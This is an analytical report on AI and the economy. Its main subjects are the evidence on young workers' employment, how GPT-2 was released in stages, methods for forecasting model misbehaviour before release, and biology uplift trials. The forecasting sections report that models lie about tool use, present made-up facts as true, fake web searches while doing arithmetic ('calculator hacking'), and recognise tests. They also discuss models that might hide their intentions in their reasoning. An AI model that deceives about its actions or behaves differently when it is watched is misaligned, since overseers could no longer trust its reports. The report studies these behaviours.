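Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) think the main cause of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers is the sharp rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they analysed 238 million US job advertisements and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Nearly half of the employment decline had happened by June 2023, when OpenAI had not yet released the business version of ChatGPT and few large firms planned to use AI.

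They also explain why a general hiring freeze would seem to target young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups keep their size because younger colleagues move up into them.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate rises hurt software firms. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is hard to explain if rates are the main cause. But they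 concede part of the argument about timing. When they compare workers within the same firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain some of the earlier fall.

The August 2026 edition of the payroll study tests several rival explanations by adjusting for other features of each occupation. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

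| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. The adjustment correctly removes a separate cause if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university. The data can't distinguish these possibilities, so the range from 9 to 18 points is more informative than either figure alone.

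Earlier over-hiring also explains some of the fall. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Leaving out technology firms and computing jobs changes little, so a correction in that industry alone can't explain the fall.

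Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government records to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. By the end of 2025, employment of young workers in exposed industries had fallen about 16% relative to the other groups. The same calculation gives declines of 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, when language models could not have been the cause. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but they seem not to have this time. The recent decline is therefore similar in size to the earlier ones, but may be unusual in its concentration among the young.

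### Studies that found no break

Researchers who look at the whole workforce mostly find little change. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab tracked the mix of occupations in the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey, and found no abrupt change after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. In 2025 they reported average effects on pay and hours close to zero, and could rule out changes of more than 1%. They found a decline among young workers, but it was no worse at workplaces that had adopted AI.

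Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant change since late 2022 in the unemployment gap between the quarter of US workers most exposed to AI and those with no exposure. However, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this drop was barely statistically significant.

Other work puts the turning point before ChatGPT. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used US unemployment insurance claims and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. A Swedish study described by ProMarket used the seven months between that country's first interest-rate rise and ChatGPT's release, and found little evidence in job advertisements that ChatGPT caused the downturn.

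Most of these results are compatible with the payroll study, which also finds no general job loss. They conflict more on the size of the decline in young workers' employment. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data for the same period. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains part of the difference. Young people are probably finding it harder to enter exposed office jobs, and AI has plausibly contributed since 2024, but 19% is too high an estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy.

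The people who produced this evidence have a stake in it. The two sceptics work for Google, Anthropic publishes research on the effects of its own product, and ADP supports the Stanford laboratory that analyses its data. These interests do not make the findings wrong, and Anthropic's economists contradicted their own chief executive.

### What the figures for late 2026 can settle

US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, and unemployment was 4.0% (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI and estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). About a quarter of US businesses use AI.

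Layoffs that companies attributed to AI averaged about 5,000 a month from May 2023 to October 2026, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports only about 1,200 AI-attributed layoffs in October. The count relies on the reasons companies give. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than falling sales, or may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also excludes people whom firms never hired, who matter most in the payroll data.

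Subtracting 208,000 from 319,000 would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because one number is a total of announcements over three and a half years and the other is the difference between current employment and an estimated trend. Few dismissed customer service workers will become electricians, and much of the construction work will end when the data centres are finished.

The adoption rate counts businesses, not workers or tasks, so it doesn't measure how much work AI does. A low rate could mean most of the disruption is still to come, or that most firms have found little use for AI.

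Low unemployment in 2026 rules out some paths to Amodei's forecast. Unemployment was 4.2% when he made it, and a straight-line rise to 10% in May 2030 would have brought it to about 5.9% by November 2026. But if AI's contribution doubles every six months and reaches 6 percentage points in May 2030, it would be only 6 ÷ 128, or about 0.05 points, in November 2026, seven doublings earlier. That is too small to detect, so one would expect the current rate both on that path and if AI never raises unemployment.

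Tracking unemployment separately among the workers most exposed to AI could give earlier warning. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a rise of about 1 point in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers relative to unexposed workers. If all the losses fell on that quarter, this would add 0.25 points to the national rate. On the doubling path, the national rate would rise by that much in early 2028 and by a full point about a year later. However, their method can't assign an exposure level to people who have never had a job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job.

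Goldman says AI could displace one in 11 workers, which is more than 14 million people on current payrolls. It expects most of the layoffs to come in a recession, because companies have historically delayed automation cuts until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In November, Goldman said the wave of layoffs was delayed and predicted another year of little hiring and little firing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

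Goldman's forecast links AI job losses to recessions, so the next recession can test it. Without that link, a forecaster could always say that missing job losses were only delayed. Young workers in exposed jobs will probably lose ground in the next recession whether or not AI is responsible, as they did after 2001 and 2008. Meng and Chen's figures of 15% and 18% can serve as the baseline. A similar decline would be weak evidence for Goldman's forecast, and a much larger one that also affected experienced workers would be strong evidence.

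## Predicting a model's misbehaviour before release

A forecast of how often a new model will lie to users or help with a crime is easier to check than a forecast about jobs in 2030, because the developer can count such replies within weeks of release. AI companies have only recently begun to publish such forecasts. When OpenAI first withheld a language model for fear of misuse, in 2019, it released the model in steps and watched what people did with each version, rather than publishing a forecast.

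### Four versions of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared from GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. They were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI first published a version less than a tenth of that size, then three larger ones over the next nine months.

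| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A list of feared misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many others could probably already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

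Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, talked to other groups building similar models, and gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, reports that OpenAI found people discussing misuse online but no direct misuse. One of the institutions, a centre for the study of terrorism, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

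This is weak evidence that it wasn't happening. OpenAI thought a detector of AI-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful, but in November it put its own detector's detection rate at about 95%. Skilled groups, such as those working for governments, were also unlikely to discuss their plans on public forums.

At each stage, OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 to everyone, whereas a staged drug trial gives the same drug to more people. If GPT-2 became worth misusing only above a certain quality, a lack of misuse of the small versions would be weak evidence about the largest. OpenAI also never said how much misuse would make it stop. In August it wrote that the credibility results made it more cautious. In November readers rated the largest version 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the previous version, and OpenAI gave this small increase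 as a reason to go ahead. A developer who considers only the latest increase could approve every release even if the total increase became large.

### The argument over withholding it

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, and that some suspected a bid for publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and had given the full model to journalists but not to academics. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, because no vendor could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

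Hugh Zhang of Stanford argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) that none of GPT-2's published samples was good enough to misuse directly. He thought secrecy suited physical dangers such as nuclear weapons, but that tools for deception lose most of their power once people know about them, as happened with Photoshop. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, replied that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. Oren Etzioni, who later predicted a "tsunami of misinformation" in the 2024 elections, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

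The nine months without visible misuse somewhat support the critics. OpenAI's caution is unlikely to explain why none was seen, because more than five groups had told the company by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. But neither the critics nor OpenAI had made a measurable forecast.

Staged release also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. CSET describes how Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that someone leaked the model twelve days after the service opened.

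### Forecasting the riskiest query

Before releasing a model, a developer has to forecast its misbehaviour from tests, which involve far fewer queries than real use. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answer in 1,000 test queries. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3 million dangerous answers per billion queries.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might produce 9,999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. An ordinary test runs each query once and will almost certainly record a refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, got more information from the same test by estimating each query's probability of producing the bad output. They call this the query's elicitation probability.

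They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. It is roughly what one would expect of the riskiest query among *n*. They found that, for large *n*:

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

The researchers estimated the positive constants C and *k* from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log Q by the same fraction. Statisticians use related formulas to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a much shorter record.

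In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. The elicitation probability that one query in 100 exceeds is 1 in 10,000, and the one that a single query in 1,000 exceeds is 1 in 100. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q has fallen from 4 to 2, so it halves with each tenfold increase:

| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Probability for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
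| 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

On this curve, asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would have about a 2% chance of producing a bad answer. Asking 100,000 such queries would produce about five bad answers.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the query counts they tried. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test scores did so 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough for a developer who only needs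 to know whether a risk is negligible or likely to appear in the first week.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence containing the dangerous information, because calculating that probability directly from the model takes little compute. A real answer could word the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, many, but not all, of the curves followed the formula.

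The larger limitation is that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. People trying to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for new models. The method forecasts what happens when people send more queries of the same kind, so its accuracy in practice depends on starting with realistic queries.

### Replaying real conversations

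OpenAI can take realistic questions from ChatGPT's logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company uses them to forecast a new model's behaviour:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
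3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model count each kind of misbehaviour according to fixed instructions, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Freezing a forecast means that nobody may adjust it once the results are known. The team also preregistered its forecasts, filing them and the rules for scoring them with a public registry, so that it could not quietly choose a more favourable scoring rule later.

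The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about the results of a web search. The main forecast was for GPT-5.4 Thinking, based on conversations with GPT-5.2. The team checked it against about 700,000 conversations from one to three weeks after release. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. The data exclude business customers, people who had opted out of sharing their chats for training, and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

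Models often recognise artificial tests, which is another reason to use real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, making the results a poor guide to ordinary use, according to the survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

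A forecast can match the later count even if the count is wrong. If the language model doing the counting misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. For several categories, the counting also relies on the new model's written reasoning, so it would fail if future models learned to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

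### Twelve correct directions out of thirteen

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI test made up of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the older test did so in 54%.

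These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13, across three releases. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, where the simulation got all four right and the older test got two right. The other nine cases are retrospective.

Three of the older test's six misses concern extremism. The test found no extremist replies from any model, so it predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the older test scores 7 out of 10. The extremism figures are also uncertain because such replies are rare. GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 amounts to about four replies in a sample of about 200,000 conversations. The simulation still looks better than the older test, but by less than the percentages suggest.

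A simulation can correctly predict whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common even when its predicted rates are wrong. Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. Hateful replies rose from 14 to 25 per 100,000 in the simulations and from 18 to 39 in reality. Both simulated rates were too low, but a fault that affects both simulations in the same way does not change which rate is higher.

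### Losing to "no change"

The team's main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates more accurately than a baseline that assumed no change from GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the hypothesis was not supported. The team's test gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

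The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | "No change" (GPT-5.2's rate) | Simulation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
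| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best prediction was that lying about tools would triple. Its worst failure was underestimating calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as though it were searching for information. This was 21 times as common as predicted. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became two and a half times as common, although the simulation had predicted a slight fall.

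The scoring rule, which resembles those used for experts' probabilities, penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count. Errors on common behaviours therefore affect the score most. The forecast for made-up facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which hurt the simulation's score more than the far larger miss on calculator hacking. The simulation would have scored better than the baseline on average if made-up facts were excluded, but much worse without its success on lying about tools. Because the result depends so heavily on two or three categories, the test cannot show that either method is generally better.

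Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But "no change" is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed, and nobody can identify those categories before release, when a developer can only see where the simulation predicts a change. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

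The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of "no change". The typical error is more informative. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate.

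### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation does not reproduce ChatGPT accurately, or because people talk to the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to the openings of real conversations that users had had with it. The model and the conversations are the same, so any difference between this simulation and GPT-5.4's real rates of misbehaviour must come mainly from the artificial environment. The difference between this simulation and the original forecast shows the effect of using conversations with GPT-5.2.

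Most of the largest errors came from the environment used to replay conversations. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team mainly suspects that its software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. Web searches are also hard to replay because the internet has changed since the original conversation.

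If the diagnosis is right, the method's worst failures are engineering problems that OpenAI can solve. But the team made the diagnosis after seeing which forecasts had failed. A better test would be to use the repaired software to forecast a later model's behaviour, with the forecast recorded before the results are known. OpenAI has continued to estimate rates of misbehaviour before release, for instance in its safety report on GPT-5.5.

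The conversations also vary. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate changed more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' instructions. A forecast that is right for the third week after release may therefore be wrong for the tenth. Williams and colleagues think they should have used only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a longer period.

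### A forecast revised after release

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic, and it filed new forecasts on 20 April. It looked at the real rates the next day. While analysing them, it found two mistakes in the figures it had filed for the rival methods. One was GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts, entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" method look worse than it was. The table shows how the p-values changed. Smaller values are stronger evidence in the simulation's favour, and the conventional threshold is 0.05.

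| Version of the analysis | Simulation against "no change" | Simulation against the older test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the team's own method look worse, and the team deserves credit for publishing all three versions. It says the final 0.047 does not count as confirmation, because the team made the corrections after seeing the results.

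The researchers made the April forecasts without seeing the results, but GPT-5.4 had been in public use for more than a month by then, so they could have picked up impressions of its behaviour. Only the March forecasts were available to anyone deciding whether to release the model, and they were not convincingly better than either alternative.

The automatic search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested even less. It found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, as the team had predicted. The only new kind the team knows of from the period is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The search found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but the researchers already knew about it by then.

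### Checks by outsiders, agents and rare failures

OpenAI's conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the study. The team therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a surprisingly small increase given the age of the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested more models in a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, and found that WildChat works much less well for misbehaviour linked to longer tasks with tools, where errors were about 37 times as large as in other categories. An outside auditor could therefore use public chats to check a company's figures for hateful replies, but they would be of little use for checking its figures for lying about tools.

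Simulating AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and editing files, poses a further problem because an unreleased agent with access to real systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to anticipate. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate those systems, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then showed a judge, also a language model, a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original files and records of earlier sessions.

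The method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI says it cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance. The method of Jones and colleagues might also help, since it estimates the probability of failures that the test did not produce.

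### One reply at a time

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would reveal little about what happens to users over months, because the simulation stops after a single reply and leaves out how the user responds. Williams and colleagues tried simulating longer exchanges and found no clear improvement, but they were predicting how often the model misbehaves, not whether its users become lonelier or more dependent.

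The openings also come from people who were using the previous model, so a simulation run before release cannot include conversations that the new model causes. For example, if the new model gradually leads someone to confide in it every night, their messages in the third month will be unlike anything in the sample.

Finally, the method counts replies, not people, so it can't show how these replies are distributed among users. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32 of every 100,000 replies. If the risk were the same for everyone, a person who received 30 replies a day would see one such reply about every 104 days. But Phang and colleagues found emotional conversations concentrated among a small group of heavy users, and these replies may be too. The 32 replies could have gone to 32 different people or all to one person. OpenAI would have to link each person's replies to find out.

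## Uplift trials in biology

Researchers have no past AI-aided biological attacks to count, and nobody could run a trial of real ones, so they use uplift studies to test whether AI helps people do the kind of work an attack would require. One group works with an AI system, the other usually has only the internet, and the difference in their performance is the estimated uplift. Estimating expected harm from that uplift requires a risk model that includes other factors, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

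### Outcome, control and effect

The outcome is what the researchers score, such as experts' ratings of a written plan or the share of people who complete a laboratory task. The control condition is what the comparison group is allowed to use. A chatbot will look more useful if that group has a printed textbook than if it has Google, so readers need to know the control condition to interpret an uplift figure.

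Researchers can express uplift in absolute or relative terms. If 2% of people succeed without AI and 6% succeed with it, the absolute uplift is 4 percentage points and the relative uplift, or risk ratio, is 3. If the rates are 40% and 44%, the absolute uplift is still 4 points but the ratio is 1.1. In both cases, AI enables 40 more people to succeed for every 1,000 who try, which is the number a forecaster of harm needs. Ratios attract more attention, and they can be very large when hardly anyone succeeds without AI.

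### Written plans and test questions

The early trials used written plans, which are cheap and safe to produce. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that access to the model improved the accuracy of their answers at most mildly, and not by a statistically significant amount. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise. Starting in the summer of 2023, RAND, a research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. It found no significant difference in the plans' viability (p = 0.64), but with only 15 teams, the trial could have missed a considerable effect.

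Gupta and colleagues, who work mostly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, wanted stricter rules for such trials. They defined in advance who counts as a non-expert and what counts as "material" uplift. Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start, while others wrote one without it and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The team confirmed material uplift in one of four weapon categories, but not in biology. The revision result is harder to interpret because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so the extra day's work might have improved those plans anyway.

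Models from 2025 did much better on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also answered four of the sets of questions, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

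Someone can answer a question about laboratory work correctly and still be unable to do the work. Biologists call the missing skill tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the physical work directly. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their filters for dangerous biology requests switched off. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The staff who judged their results didn't know who had used AI.

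The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Three formed the "core" sequence, which stood in for the work of building a virus. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing all three.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
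| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome and better on four of the five separate tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). AI users succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped.

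### What four successes out of 77 can rule out

The percentages for the main outcome represent four people who succeeded with AI and five who succeeded without it. The absolute difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 calculated from those counts. The risk ratio is 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or making success more than two and a half times as likely. For example, true success rates of about 3.2% without AI and 8.5% with it would give a ratio near the upper limit. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

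A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and 153 people would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

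The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit is the same as before by coincidence), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They also found that completion was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. However, the steps within a task aren't independent evidence, because the same people account for all of them and someone who started well is counted repeatedly. The researchers also chose the combined analysis after the trial. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish it.

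### Reassurance and its critics

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people beforehand, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

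*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes with "some confidence" that there was no large effect. A senior author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from written tests. People who take this view can argue that tacit knowledge is a barrier that a chatbot doesn't remove.

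Others replied that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough, and there is now some evidence for this. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a planning step in the DNA task that people could complete entirely on a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as getting it right, but according to the notebooks, only 29 started their final attempt with a workable plan. Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

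Wrong advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that had looked like poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since those who planned correctly were probably more capable to begin with. The reanalysis also can't show that the AI group would have outperformed the internet group if the advice had been right.

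Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift with models from about the same period, so the models' age alone can't explain the difference between the two trials' results. The laboratory trial is good evidence that these models did not make novices several times as likely to succeed at the whole sequence. It is weak evidence about later models and almost no evidence about trained biologists, who could recognise bad advice. METR's author considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run.

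### How such trials go wrong

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. They list nine problems and nine partial remedies. The laboratory trial ran into several of these problems even though its team had prepared for them.

The problem most specific to AI is that the model can change during the trial, sometimes without notice. One interviewee found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to answer, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues want developers to guarantee researchers a fixed, labelled version throughout a study. Hong and colleagues instead gave the AI group two new models partway through their trial. This was fair, since everyone in the group got them at the same time, and realistic, since an attacker would also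 switch to a better model. But the result applies to a changing mixture of models.

People in the control group may also use AI on the side, which makes the two groups more alike and hides some of the uplift. This is usually harder to prevent than outside drug use in a drug trial, because anyone with a phone can find a chatbot. Researchers can supply locked-down laptops, block AI websites, and offer an "amnesty" at the end so that participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and blocked AI tools, but four of the 76 control participants still reported occasional use. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions.

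Participants' skill with AI matters too. A beginner may get little help from a model that would help them considerably after six months of practice. Researchers can train everyone first, or measure people's skill and balance it between the groups. The laboratory trial included four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never gave the models a photograph of their work. Participants who used the models more intensively were not clearly more successful, so it's uncertain whether more training would have helped much.

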